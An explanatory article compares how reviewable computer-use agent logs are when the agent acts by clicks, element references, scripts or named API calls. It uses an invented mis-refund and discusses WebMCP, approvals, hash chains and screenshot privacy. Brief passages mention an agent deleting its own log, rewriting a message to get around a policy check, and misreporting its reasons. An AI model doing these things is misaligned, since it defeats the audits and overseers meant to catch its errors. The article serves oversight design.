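# Reviewing what a computer-use agent did: pixel-level GUI actions and semantic API calls compared

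## One task recorded as clicks and as named calls

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software on someone's behalf. It follows instructions given in ordinary language and works in a browser, on a phone or on a desktop computer. It uses either the clicks and keystrokes that a human would use or commands that the software offers to other programs. Google's developer guide *Computer use* mentions data entry, website testing and price research as typical jobs.

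When an agent makes a mistake, somebody has to work out from the record what happened. How hard this is depends a good deal on how the agent acted. A click leaves a pair of screen coordinates in the record, while a named command such as `create_refund` leaves its name and the details the agent passed with it. Reviewability is how accurately and easily a person can establish from the record what an agent did, why, and with what effect.

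### How the agent works

The AI model inside the agent takes in text and images and produces text, so it cannot move a mouse itself. A second program, the harness, takes the screenshots, carries out the model's actions and writes the log. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a developer guide from earlier in 2026, compares the harness to "the hands on the keyboard and mouse".

Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documents a loop in which the harness first sends the model the user's instruction and a list of available actions. The model often replies first by requesting a screenshot, which the harness captures and sends back. The model then returns an action, such as `left_click` at coordinate [512, 742], and the harness performs the click and reports a result. Another screenshot shows the model what changed. The cycle repeats until the model answers in plain text without requesting another action.

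There can be fewer screenshots than this suggests. Anthropic's tool lets the model return several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and then a screenshot, and only the screenshot action has to produce an image. The harness can answer the click with text as short as "OK", which shows that it sent the click but not that the click landed on the right thing. A reader could misread OpenAI's "completed" status even more badly. In OpenAI's current computer-use guide, it means that the model has finished writing the call, which the harness may not have run yet.

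*A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) uses the following notation for the loop. At step *t* the computer is in state *s_t*, and the agent receives only a partial view of it, the observation *o_t*. For example, a screenshot shows the foreground window but leaves out most of what is running. Given *o_t* and the user's instruction *i*, the agent picks an action *a_t* from its action space, the set of actions it can issue. The trajectory is the full sequence of observations and actions in one run, ((*o_0*, *a_0*), (*o_1*, *a_1*), …).

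An action log is the ordered record of the actions, with any context the harness stored beside them. A bare log has no such context, so it contains only *a_0*, *a_1* and so on, without the observations or the instruction. Bare logs are the right place to start because they isolate what the actions themselves contribute. A human reviewer will usually want a trace, which is a richer account of the run with its steps, stated reasons, summaries and screenshots.

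### Four kinds of action

Sager and colleagues reviewed 87 published agents and sorted their actions into four types. Mouse and keyboard actions are the most literal type. These pixel-level actions contain only coordinates, keys or text, such as a left click at (912, 540).

Other agents use element actions, which target a specific control, such as the button named "Send", wherever it is on the screen. The agent needs a list of controls to do this, and usually gets it from the accessibility tree, a structured list of on-screen controls that an application exposes to screen readers and other software. The tree includes each control's name, role (such as "button" or "text box") and states (such as "checked").

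The survey's third type is the task-tailored action, such as `send_email` or `create_event`. Semantic API calls belong to this type. An API (application programming interface) is the set of operations that a piece of software offers to other programs, and a semantic API call uses one of these operations by name, with named arguments, as in `create_refund(order_id, amount)`. One such call typically replaces a series of clicks. Finally, the model can write a short program and have the harness run it.

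Turning a model's plan into an action often requires a step called grounding. If the model decides in words to "click the submit button", grounding finds the matching screen location or control. The result is a pair of coordinates for a pixel-level action or an identifier for an element action. In either case, the log may not include the model's original words.

### A refund that goes wrong

In this invented example, a support worker at an online shop asks an agent to refund one damaged mug, priced at £18.50, on order 4471. The agent refunds the whole order, £62.00, so the customer receives £43.50 too much.

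The worker's screen measures 2560×1600 pixels. The harness shrinks each screenshot to 1280×800, a size Anthropic recommends for web applications, before sending it to the model. The order page has two buttons, one above the other, both running from x 1700 to 1960 on the full-size screen. "Refund item" runs from y 990 to 1050, measured from the top, and "Refund full order" runs from y 1060 to 1120. The agent clicks (912, 540) on the smaller screenshot, and the harness doubles both numbers to (1824, 1080), which puts the pointer on "Refund full order".

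To keep the comparison fair, suppose that the agent makes the same mistake whichever kind of action it uses.

**Pixel-level actions.** Anthropic's documentation advises developers to keep a log of all actions and supplies a one-line format for it, with the action, its parameters and the result. In that format the run looks like this:

```
Action: left_click, Params: {'coordinate': [640, 96]}, Result: OK
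Action: type, Params: {'text': '4471'}, Result: OK
Action: key, Params: {'text': 'Return'}, Result: OK
Action: left_click, Params: {'coordinate': [912, 540]}, Result: OK
```

A reader can guess that the agent looked up something numbered 4471. The last line records the click that cost the shop £43.50, but it looks exactly like the first. The meaning of the coordinates also varies by vendor. Google's models place clicks on a 1000×1000 grid whatever the screen size, so a Gemini agent clicking the same spot would log roughly (712, 675).

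**Element actions.** Anthropic's *Browser use tool* gives the model the accessibility tree as lines of text, each ending in a short reference, and the model can then click on a reference. For the refund page, the tree and the click that followed might be:

```
button "Refund item" [ref_13]
button "Refund full order" [ref_14]

left_click {"target": {"type": "ref", "ref": "ref_14"}}
Result: Clicked element ref_14
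```

A reviewer who has the tree can see which button the agent pressed. Without it, `ref_14` is no more informative than (912, 540), and arguably less, since coordinates at least identify a region of the screen. Anthropic's references are valid only until the tab loads another page or the page's structure changes materially, so a reviewer cannot recover the label by reopening the page later. Playwright, a browser-automation library, uses the same scheme. Its documentation shows a "Submit" button with the reference `e12`, then a click that includes only `e12`. An element log is therefore readable if the harness saved the tree, or at least copied the control's name into the log line.

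**A semantic API call.** If the shop's software offers refunds as a named operation, the log can be a single line:

```
create_refund(order_id="4471", scope="order")
```

Here the record contains the operation, the order and the extent of the refund. A reviewer who knows that the customer complained about one mug will notice `scope="order"`, which indicates a refund of the whole order. But a call can do something other than its name suggests, and the record leaves out the amount, £62.00.

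**A script of clicks.** This form has become common. OpenAI recommends code execution for its GPT-6 Astra model and keeps the click-by-click tool as an alternative. Its guide defines a tool named `exec_py` with one argument, `code`, which holds a Python script. The harness runs the script on a desktop where PyAutoGUI, a library that moves the mouse and presses keys, is available. The tool's description tells the model to work in screenshot coordinates and to check the screen after a short group of actions. The guide adds that if the harness has shrunk the screenshot, something must map the coordinates back before the click happens. In an invented script for the refund, the model does this itself by multiplying by two:

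```
exec_py(code=
    pyautogui.click(640*2, 96*2)
    pyautogui.write("4471")
    pyautogui.press("enter")
    time.sleep(2)
    pyautogui.click(912*2, 540*2)
    display(pyautogui.screenshot())
)
```

Like the API call, this log has one entry with a named tool and a named argument, but the name is `exec_py` for every task the agent performs, and the argument is a list of unlabelled clicks. The script takes its only screenshot after the money has been sent. OpenAI warns in its integration recipes that "a single script can perform many actions". If a script contains loops or conditions, the code in the log shows what the agent might have done, and the reviewer needs the script's output or some other trace of its execution to learn which branch ran.

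Code can be easier to read than this. OpenAI's JavaScript version of the tool gives the model Playwright instead of PyAutoGUI, and a Playwright script can select a button by its name. Sager and colleagues draw the same distinction between scripts built on general-purpose clicking functions and scripts built on functions made for the task. The readability of the log therefore depends more on the kind of action in the code than on whether the agent used code.

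### What a review has to establish

A reviewer of the refund must establish what the agent did, to which object, with what effect, why, and on whose authority.

The first part of that list is standard in security auditing. Tarleton State University's *AU-3*, which sets out a control from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue, requires audit records to establish the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people and objects associated with it. Type, object and outcome correspond closely to the questions of what was done, to which object and with what effect. Time and place are easy to record because a harness can add them to every line.

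That control does not mention the reasons for an action. Perhaps they mattered less when most actors were people, because an investigator could ask them. The NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) includes questions about how an agent might convey the intent of its actions and how it could prove its authority to perform a specific one.

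Against these five questions, the bare logs of the refund do as follows.

| Bare log | What was done | To which object | With what effect | For what reason | On whose authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-level actions | Clicks and typing; no sign of a refund | A typed "4471", unexplained | No | No | No |
| Element actions, references only | Clicks and typing; no sign of a refund | A typed "4471", unexplained | No | No | No |
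| Element actions with control names | Pressed "Refund full order" | Very probably order 4471 | No | No | No |
| Script of coordinate clicks | Clicks and typing, in one entry | A typed "4471", unexplained | No | No | No |
| Semantic API call | Requested a refund | The whole of order 4471 | No | No | No |

The named call is clearly the best record of what the agent did and to which object, and a named element is nearly as good. The call is weaker evidence of the effect than one might expect, because it records a request, which the shop's system could have rejected. When a developer sets up a named operation through OpenAI's function calling, the application sends back an output with the same identifier as the call, and a harness that stores this output could show that £62.00 left the account. This output is extra context, though, and a screenshot of the confirmation page can add similar evidence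 to a pixel-level log.

None of the records gives a reason or authority for the refund. A whole-order refund is equally consistent with an agent that misunderstood the request and one that understood it but picked the wrong button. Some products record a reason by default. Each action from Google's recent models includes an `intent` field, such as "Click the search box to type the destination." A pixel-level action with this field gives the reviewer more information about purpose than the bare `create_refund` line does. The model writes the text itself, so the reviewer still has to decide how far to believe it.

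A log of the model's actions is almost useless for establishing whether they were authorized, because permission comes from outside the model, in the worker's instruction or in an approval along the way. OpenAI tells developers, "The model's request to act is not user permission." Google's tool can mark an action as requiring the user's confirmation, and OpenAI's sample code prints every script and waits for a person to type "yes" before running it. Either exchange would be worth keeping. In the OpenAI sample, however, the "yes" covers the whole script, so someone who approved the refund script above would have approved `click(912*2, 540*2)` without a label identifying the button.

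None of the five bare logs shows the mistake. `create_refund(order_id="4471", scope="order")` is an ordinary refund that the shop may issue dozens of times a day. It is an error here only because the request was to refund one mug, and that request is in the conversation with the model, not in the list of actions. According to Anthropic, a session's screenshots, mouse actions and keystrokes stay in the developer's own environment, so the developer decides whether a reviewer can compare the request with the actions.

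## Choosing clicks, element actions or named calls with review in mind

Developers usually choose an agent's action space based on cost, speed and whether the software has an API. The choice also determines much of the evidence a reviewer will have, and writers on the subject disagree about which kind of action is easier to follow.

### The case for clicks

*API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025), written at Microsoft, argues that a person can watch clicks happen. It compares the two kinds of agent on nine dimensions, from efficiency to security. Its "GUI agents" work through the windows and buttons made for people, so the term covers both pixel-level and element actions. Its "API agents" call predefined functions. On transparency, the paper rates GUI agents as "step-by-step, visually traceable" and API agents as "often hidden, back-end driven".

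Transparency here means how clearly a user can see the agent carry out a task. A GUI agent takes the steps a person would, in the same windows, and each click and text entry appears as it happens. To schedule a meeting, it opens the calendar, fills in the fields and presses the button, so a user who notices a wrong date can stop it before it saves. An API agent creates the same meeting with one call, and the user typically sees the finished event without knowing which operation produced it. Zhang and colleagues add that people find steps like their own easier to understand, which builds trust. They see the greatest benefit in step-by-step verification, training simulations and work that needs visual confirmation.

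In the refund example, a worker watching the screen would have seen the pointer land on "Refund full order". The click sends the money at once, so the worker might have been too late to stop it, but would have seen £62.00 on the confirmation page and known that something was wrong.

The paper argues all of this without measuring it. It has no experiment in which people watch an agent and try to spot a mistake, and its passage on transparency has no data or citations. It also assumes that the user is at the screen and that nothing displays the API calls, but a developer can change either of these. An agent can click on a remote machine that nobody is watching, and a harness can print every call before running it, as OpenAI's sample code does with scripts. API calls are "hidden" in many products because of how those products present them.

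### The case for named calls

The opposing case favors named calls because each one has a name and a set of arguments. Before the agent starts, an administrator can list the available operations and permit them one at a time. During the run, the harness can check each call against a declared format. Afterwards, anyone with the log can search it.

In their discussion of security, Zhang and colleagues argue that a developer can give each API operation its own access control and rate limit, whereas a GUI agent can accidentally trigger any privileged or destructive control on the screen. The shop could split `create_refund` into `refund_item` and `refund_order`, let the agent use `refund_item` freely, and hold every `refund_order` for a person's approval. That rule would have stopped the mug refund before any money moved. The shop can't write the same rule for a click at (912, 540) unless the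 harness identifies what is under the pointer before the click. With element actions, it could hold every click on a button named "Refund full order", but the rule would fail if someone renamed the button.

The declared format is usually a schema, a machine-readable list of the arguments a call takes and the values each may have. A schema for `create_refund` might require an order number and limit `scope` to "item" or "order". The harness could then reject a call with no order number, or one with a scope of "mug". It would accept the faulty refund, because "order" is an allowed value. In another refund example, from InfoQ (2026), the agent can call the refund workflow but the policy behind it is out of date, so the agent carries out the wrong action "cleanly".

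In a comment on *Incubation* (2026), a design review by the World Wide Web Consortium's Technical Architecture Group (W3C TAG), Idan Levin argued for named calls on the grounds that a dedicated interface gives a site a single point from which to limit agents and watch their activity. Levin's company has published a benchmark of web agents, but it doesn't test that claim. In that benchmark, agents working through the page used roughly five to ten times the tokens and cost per task and took four to five times as long. Those are good reasons to prefer named calls, but they don't show whether a reviewer finds mistakes sooner.

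### One run and a thousand runs

Much of the disagreement comes from picturing different reviewers. Zhang and colleagues have in mind an end user who watches the agent live. Levin's single point of control would mainly help an administrator, who sets rules in advance and audits the results later, often without watching any sessions.

For a single refund with the worker at the screen, Zhang and colleagues are probably right. The worker knows the request, recognises the page and needs no training to read a button. If the agent makes an API call instead and the product displays only "Refund issued", the worker has less information to check. But an administrator who opens the log the next day can read the call in a few seconds and would learn almost nothing from the bare clicks. Displaying the call on the worker's screen, with the amount, would remove most of the worker's disadvantage.

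Suppose instead that the agent handles a thousand refunds in a month. If each takes a minute on screen, watching them all takes almost 17 hours, and a reviewer whose attention drifts may miss the one that matters. The four-line click log from the refund example becomes 4,000 lines. The reviewer could search it for clicks at (912, 540), but this finds the whole-order refunds only if the button is always in the same place. An order with more items would probably push the button down the page.

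The same month recorded as named calls is a thousand lines, and a filter on `scope="order"` might leave 80, which the reviewer can compare with the customers' requests in an afternoon. The filter helps find the mistake in the example but hides its reverse. If a customer who should have received a whole-order refund got £18.50, the call is one of the 920 that the filter removed. The reviewer needs both the requests and the calls to find it.

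Website operators have met the same limit. In the August minutes of W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), Yoav Weiss, who works on agent tools for Shopify storefronts, wanted to know "Did the user achieve what they were trying to do?" A site can record each call an agent makes to its operations, but it is much harder to learn which agent made the call or whether a confused agent still gave the user a good result. Weiss doubted that browsers could give developers those signals in enough detail.

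Named calls also allow live review without a person watching. In guidance for agent builders, Chrome for Developers (2026) recommends a "critic", a second model that compares the user's request with the function name and arguments before the call runs. A critic given "refund one damaged mug" and `scope="order"` would have a fair chance of stopping the call, whether on the first run or the thousandth. With only a pair of coordinates, it would have almost nothing to compare with the request, though it could do better if it also received the screenshot.

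### WebMCP: named calls on a page the user can see

Developers at Google and Microsoft are leading work on WebMCP, a browser feature meant to serve both reviewers. A web page declares operations, called tools, and an agent in the browser calls them while the user has the same page open. The name comes from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools on a server. WebMCP borrows the idea but doesn't use the protocol.

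Klepper and Beaufort (2026), in *Imperative API*, document the format. The page registers each tool with a name, a description in ordinary language, a schema for its inputs and the JavaScript function that does the work. A refund tool for the shop might look like this:

```
document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "create_refund",
  description: "Refund one item or a whole order.",
  inputSchema: {
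    type: "object",
    properties: {
      order_id: { type: "string" },
      item_id:  { type: "string" },
      scope:    { type: "string", enum: ["item", "order"] }
    },
    required: ["order_id", "scope"]
  },
  annotations: { consequentialHint: true },
  execute: async (input) => { /* the shop's own code */ }
});
```

The agent's call, in the form shown in Chrome for Developers' *WebMCP and AI agents*, would then be:

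```
{ "tool": "create_refund",
  "arguments": { "order_id": "4471", "scope": "order" } }
```

A WebMCP tool call is as readable as the API call in the earlier log. Chromestatus, Google's tracker for Chrome features, describes a debugging interface that can list a page's tools and log every call an agent makes. A reviewer will also need the tool's definition, because the page can change it at any time. *When to use WebMCP and MCP* (Klepper and Kulikowski, 2026) explains that WebMCP tools exist only while the page is open. A harness can fetch the name, description and schema with `getTools()` and save them beside the call. Otherwise, anyone reviewing an old log has to assume that the definition of `create_refund` hasn't changed since the call.

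How much the user sees depends on the site. Chrome for Developers (2026), in an overview of WebMCP, states that tools run visibly on the page. The format doesn't guarantee this, since `execute` can hold any code. Google's booking example has one working line, which sends the booking to the server and contains no instruction to change the page. Matthew Atkinson, a TAG reviewer, objected in August that the specification promises collaboration between people and agents but defines calls that the user can't see. WebKit's developers also noted, in a passage quoted in hidde.blog's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*, that the specification doesn't guarantee that a tool does what its description declares.

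A version of WebMCP based on HTML forms comes closer to serving both reviewers. The site adds a tool name and description to an ordinary form, and the agent fills it in. According to Chrome for Developers' *Declarative API*, the user must then click Submit, unless the site adds the `toolautosubmit` attribute, which lets the agent submit the form. A worker would see "whole order" selected on the screen before the money left the shop's account, and an administrator would still get a named call with arguments. Site developers have shown little interest in the form version so far. In August, Dominic Farolino, one of WebMCP's developers, told the TAG that sites in Chrome's public trial had registered JavaScript tools about 172 million times and form tools about 20,000 times. Those figures count registrations, which a page can repeat, so they don't show how often agents used either kind.

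#### Confirmation

WebMCP has two other ways to involve the user before an action takes effect. One is the `consequentialHint` in the refund tool above, which marks an action as significant or hard to reverse so that the agent or browser can ask for confirmation. The site sets this label, and it is false by default, so the guidance for agent builders is to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or its `readOnlyHint` indicates otherwise.

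The other is `requestUserInteraction()`, which lets the page open its own dialog in the middle of a call. The draft specification, the Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP*, includes the function but leaves its steps as "TODO". In the May minutes, W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), Microsoft developer Brandon Walderman gave the example of a tool that orders a product and shows the user a checkout form along the way. The page handles the form, and the agent receives only the final result. The agent's log would then contain an order but no approval, even though the user had given one. A harness that relies on the log to show that the user authorized an action would need the site to report the approval back.

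The site's own records may also fail to distinguish the agent's actions from the worker's. Klepper and Kulikowski note that a WebMCP tool uses the user's current login, while an MCP server uses its own credentials. Unless the site marks agent calls separately, its server may record the agent's refund under the worker's name. For forms, the browser partly addresses this by setting a field called `agentInvoked` to true when an agent triggers the submission.

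#### Standing in late 2026

WebMCP is in use but far from settled. The specification is a community draft and is not on the W3C's standards track. Chrome's public trial began with version 149, and in May Chromestatus listed version 157 as the estimated release. In documentation dated 26 November, Klepper and Beaufort list features for versions 159 and 160 and still warn that the design may change. *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* (Nabors, 2026) reported in September that ChatGPT's built-in browser also supported WebMCP. Shopify storefronts already offer agents tools for searching the catalogue and managing orders.

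Other browser makers disagree about WebMCP. Grigsby (2026), in *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users*, reported that Apple's Safari team formally opposed it in June. The team would rather improve the labels and structure of the page itself, which would help agents, human users and screen readers. For a reviewer, that would favour element actions, since better-labelled pages produce better-labelled clicks. Mozilla has been more receptive and in October was working with WebMCP's developers on changes. The TAG hadn't finished its review by 26 October, but in an interim comment it warned that a "web for agents" could emerge that people could no longer use in the ordinary way, and that users might not be able to tell which tools a page offered without asking the agent.

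### Named functions with clicks underneath

Many older programs have no API and never will. A developer can still write a wrapper, a function that operates the program's windows, and give the agent only that function. Zhang and colleagues describe an accounting program in which a person must go through several menus and dialog boxes to produce a financial report. With a wrapper, the agent calls `GenerateReport(startDate, endDate)` and the wrapper operates the menus and dialog boxes.

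Zhang and colleagues present this as a convenience for developers, and warn that the wrapper still depends on interface elements that may change. The danger for a reviewer is that the log can then be wrong while looking perfectly clear. Suppose the shop has wrapped its refund page, and for a one-item refund the wrapper clicks (1830, 1020) on the full-size screen, the middle of "Refund item". One day the shop removes a 70-pixel notice from above the buttons and everything below moves up. "Refund full order" now runs from y 990 to 1050, so the click lands on it. The log reads:

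```
create_refund(order_id="4471", item_id="mug", scope="item")
Result: OK
```

The agent chose correctly, but the shop still lost £43.50. A reviewer reading this log would reach the wrong conclusion, whereas a bare click log would only have left them uninformed. To prevent this, the wrapper has to log its own clicks, with each control's name where available, and attach them to the call that caused them. It should also return what the program displayed at the end, such as "£62.00 refunded", instead of "OK". A WebMCP tool that runs the site's own refund code avoids this particular failure because moving a button doesn't affect it.

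Some systems also switch between calls and clicks during a task. UFO, an agent for Windows, uses an application's API where there is one and falls back on the interface where there isn't. Zhang and colleagues consider it a benefit that users don't have to see this choice, but the log should still show it. An administrator who searches a month of mixed runs for `create_refund` will find none of the refunds that the agent made by clicking, and could easily mistake the results for a complete count.

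### How to choose

Zhang and colleagues recommend API agents where stable, documented APIs exist, GUI agents for older software and visual work, and a mixture where an API covers only part of the job. Adding the needs of review gives a procedure with four questions:

1. **Is there an API for the task?** If there is, start from named calls. If not, use element actions and save the name of each control. Keep pixel-level actions for things like drawing, where there may be no control to name, and plan to store screenshots. If the agent will mix calls and clicks, record which it used at each step.

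2. **Can someone undo the action?** If not, require approval immediately before it, whichever kind of action the agent uses, and show the approver the object and the amount. The W3C group found the boundary hard to draw when it discussed such labels in May. Drafting an email is reversible and sending it isn't, but a calendar invitation to other people was harder to classify. One participant suggested asking whether other people would notice the action, which is a sensible test when in doubt.

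3. **How many runs will there be?** For a handful of reversible tasks with the user present, visible clicks are good enough. Once there are more sessions than anyone will watch, the log has to be searchable, which means named calls or named controls. If the software allows neither, the developer should budget for people to go through recordings, or run fewer tasks.

4. **Who will review the work, and when?** An end user watching live needs the action to appear on the page, in words that the user already knows. An administrator auditing later needs the calls, their results and the original requests in one place. If both will review it, a form that the agent fills in and the user submits is a good choice for occasional high-stakes actions. For a thousand refunds a month, the shop would do better to let `refund_item` run unattended and keep a person's approval for `refund_order`.

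## Recording a GUI session so that it can be reviewed

When an agent works by clicking, the harness has to save the screen during the run, because nobody can capture it afterwards. A reviewer who opens order 4471 the morning after the mistake will find a refunded order, and the page may no longer have refund buttons. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) contrasts clicking with text commands, whose output the harness can usually fetch again.

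### What one step should contain

Here is an invented record of the click that refunded the whole order. `model_saw` is the screenshot the model acted on, and `before` is a new one taken just before the click.

```
{
  "step": 4,
  "model_saw":  {"image": "003_after.png",  "time": "10:14:02.118"},
  "before":     {"image": "004_before.png", "time": "10:14:07.290"},
  "action":     {"type": "left_click", "model_xy": [912, 540],
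                 "screen_xy": [1824, 1080], "time": "10:14:07.310"},
  "scale":      {"screen": [2560, 1600], "screenshot": [1280, 800]},
  "window":     {"title": "Order 4471", "address": "/orders/4471"},
  "a11y_tree":  "004_tree.json",
  "typed_text": null,
  "result":     {"status": "click sent", "error": null},
  "after":      {"image": "004_after.png",  "time": "10:14:09.402"},
  "approval":   {"required": false},
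  "prev_hash":  "9c41..."
}
```

Most of these fields help with one of the five review questions in particular.

| Field | Question it serves | What a reviewer can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Times | What was done, and in what order | Match the click to the refund in the shop's own system |
| Screenshot before | To which object | See the button under the pointer |
| Screenshot after | With what effect | See that the page reported £62.00 |
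| Coordinates and scale | To which object | Mark the click in the right place on the image |
| Active window or web address | To which object | Confirm that the page belonged to order 4471 |
| Accessibility snapshot | To which object | Look up the button's name as text |
| Typed text | What was done | Learn what the agent entered, and search for it |
| Execution result | With what effect | Tell a click that failed from one that went through |
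| Approval | On whose authority | Find out who agreed, and to what |

The record should also include the worker's request to refund one damaged mug, since it is the best evidence of why the agent acted. The harness needs to save the request only once per run, along with any later message that changed it.

A reviewer can easily forget the scale and mark (912, 540) on a full-size capture of the worker's screen. That puts the click almost 800 pixels to the left of both refund buttons, and the reviewer may conclude that the agent clicked on nothing. Saving both pairs of coordinates and both image sizes prevents this mistake.

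An execution result of "click sent" is weak evidence that the click had an effect. *Tactile* (2026), a design for software that sits between an agent and the desktop, calls for evidence after every action that changes something, so that a developer can judge whether the action worked. For the refund, this evidence is the after-image and, if the shop can supply it, the matching entry from its payment system.

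The record of an approval should contain more than a "yes". *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes saving the approver's identity, the prompt they saw and the time. In real deployments, it would also save a signature tying the approval to that one action. Shah and Kathrotia add a count of how many times the agent has used each approval. If the refund page times out and the agent tries again, the count would show that one approval had been used for two refunds.

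Failed and blocked attempts should also be recorded. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tries to send an email, hits a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log contained only the sent email, an auditor couldn't tell an ordinary message from an attempt to get around the policy.

Nian and colleagues also prove that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant records contains, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent followed the rule, however many events the log has. For example, if the shop requires approval for refunds above £50, a log without an approval field can't show whether the £62.00 refund followed the rule. The sample record therefore has `"required": false` instead of an empty space, which could equally mean that the harness failed to save an approval.

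### Approvals and timestamps

Shah and Kathrotia report that when researchers replayed existing agent logs, the logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. The finding comes from *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, in which Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) examined logs from three research benchmarks. They found explicit approvals in none of 6,899 runs from AgentDojo, 6 of 483 from STAC and 2 of 571 from R-Judge. The logs from all three gave the order of the calls but no real timestamps.

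These gaps made the logs much less useful for checking rules. Kekatos and colleagues ran the logs through a monitor with rules such as "a destructive action needs an earlier approval". Because AgentDojo has no approvals, the monitor had to flag every action of a risky kind. It flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks, but also 36 of the 123 harmless runs.

The benchmarks record tool calls, not screenshots or clicks, so the finding shows that even a record of named calls can be incomplete. It is weak evidence about commercial products. AgentDojo lacks approvals because it gives the agent one message and then lets it work alone, so the user has no chance to approve anything. In τ-bench, by contrast, the rules require the agent to ask before changing a customer's data, and Kekatos and colleagues found that the user gave permission before the change in 1,039 of its 1,980 runs. An approval field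 is therefore useful only if the product asks for approvals. Timestamps are simpler, since the harness can add one to every record without changing how the agent works.

### Linking each click to a screen

Shah and Kathrotia propose two linked records for GUI agents. The observation record holds a hash of the screenshot, a short fingerprint computed from the file. It also lists the regions that a screen parser, a program that picks out likely buttons, text and icons from an image, found in the screenshot. The action record holds the clicked element or coordinates and a link to the observation record.

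The link between a click and its screenshot lets a reviewer go from the refund click straight to the image the model was using, which matters when an agent takes many screenshots or has several similar pages open. The parsed regions help locate what the agent clicked, but pixels alone don't show where a button came from. A fake "Refund" button in an advert could look the same as the shop's own. The harness needs information from the page or the operating system to tell them apart. Without that information, it has to treat everything on the screen as untrusted.

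The hash in the record can confirm that a saved screenshot is the original, but nobody can rebuild the image from it, so the harness has to archive the screenshot itself.

Shah and Kathrotia tested their wider record format on 240 runs, half of them with deliberately introduced faults. The exact step at fault could be identified from the full records in 98.3% of the faulty runs, compared with 16.7% from a log of tool calls alone. Without the links from each piece of content to its source, the figure fell to 48.3%. This is good evidence for recording those links, but the faults involved things like memory, reused approvals and incomplete rollbacks. They leave broader testing on web and desktop interfaces for later, so the format for screenshots is still a proposal.

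### Why the harness writes the record

Shah and Kathrotia have the harness, rather than the model, write every record, because the harness has the exact coordinates it sent and any error that came back, and the model can misreport what it read or why it acted. The model's own account of each step would be easy to read, and it can still be useful if the record labels it as the model's.

They also keep the records in a store that the agent can't change, because a computer-use agent may be able to open a file manager and delete a log saved on the same desktop. Sending each record to another machine as the step finishes prevents this, and also preserves the log if the desktop crashes.

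A hash chain makes later changes to the records visible. Each record includes the hash of the one before it:

*prev_i* = *H*(*e_(i−1)*)

Here *e_(i−1)* is the previous record and *H* is the hash function. Changing even one character of a record changes its hash. If someone changes the order number typed in step 2 from 4471 to 4417, the hash of step 2 no longer matches the one stored in step 3, and anyone who recomputes the chain will find the break. If each record also includes the hashes of its screenshots, swapping an image also breaks the chain.

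No later record can expose a change to the last one, which in the refund run is the click that matters. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this weakness by tampering with ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. A plain chain caught edits and deletions at nine of them but missed those at the final event. A second check, which sealed the events in batches of 100, caught all ten. The whole system added about 48 millionths of a second per event, far less time than it takes to capture a screenshot.

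Someone who controls the entire file can rewrite a record and recompute every hash after it. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026), an article on an open-source logging tool, describes the usual defence, which is to have an outside witness regularly store the number of records and the latest hash. The operator then can't rewrite or delete records the witness has already covered without someone noticing.

No chain can show that the harness recorded everything. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness isn't a goal of their recorder, since an action that bypasses it leaves nothing to hash. A chain also can't show that a record is accurate. If the harness wrote "OK" for a refund that failed, that record will still pass every check of the chain.

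### Two recorders in one toolkit

Cua, an open-source toolkit for computer-use agents, has two ways to record a session, both documented in its *Tracing API*. Neither is sufficient for review in its default form.

| | Tracing | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Main content | Clicks, typing and other calls to the computer, with results | The agent's reasoning and chosen actions |
| Screenshots | After each key action | Once per agent turn |
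| Accessibility tree | Optional, off by default | No |
| Developer's own notes | Yes | No |
| Works with | Any program or person using the computer | Cua's own agent only |

Tracing better records what happened on the computer, while trajectories better show what the model was trying to do. Tracing saves the time of each event and any error. It also takes a screenshot when recording starts, so each action has an earlier image to use as its "before". For review, it is sensible for a developer to run both at once with the accessibility tree turned on.

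Cua's sample record of a click includes coordinates, a time, a success flag and the name of the image taken afterward, but no screen scale, window title or approval. A developer can add the missing fields as notes during the run. The output is an ordinary folder or ZIP archive, and the documentation doesn't describe a hash chain, so anyone who wants to detect later edits would have to add one.

### How much storage it takes

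Suppose a desktop task takes 200 steps, and the harness saves two images of 400 kB at each step:

200 × 2 × 400 kB = 160 MB

If the agent could do the same task with ten named calls, the log would take 10 kB at 1 kB per record. The screenshots take 160 MB, which is 16,000 times as much. The comparison is rough, because image size depends on resolution and content, and the 160 MB leaves out the accessibility trees. Shah and Kathrotia's own estimate is of the same order. They expect screenshots for a thousand recorded events to take hundreds of megabytes or more, against about half a megabyte for the text records.

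The harness can halve the figure by saving only the after-images and using each one as the next step's "before". The reviewer then loses the image from the moment of the click, which is sometimes the only evidence that the screen had changed since the previous step. Shah and Kathrotia suggest saving cropped regions or only the parts that changed. A small crop around the refund click would include the button's name but could leave out the amount, so crops need wide margins.

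Recordings of short tasks take up little storage. The refund takes four actions, so recording it with two images per action takes 3.2 MB, and a thousand refunds a month would take 3.2 GB. How long the shop must keep the recordings depends partly on the law. Storage becomes a constraint when an agent works for hours at a time or a company runs thousands of long sessions a day.

### What screenshots expose

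Privacy is a harder problem than storage. A screenshot includes everything in view, whether or not the task needed it. *MaskClaw* (2026), a privacy tool for GUI agents, gives private messages, account identifiers and medical records as examples of such content. On the worker's screen, the screenshot might include another customer's address or a colleague's chat message, though neither person is connected with the mug.

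Typed text is also a privacy risk. Cua records the text an agent types, including passwords, but only the length of the clipboard's contents. An example of "privacy-conscious" tracing in its documentation turns off screenshots and keeps the log of calls. This keeps bystanders out of the recording but still saves any password the agent typed.

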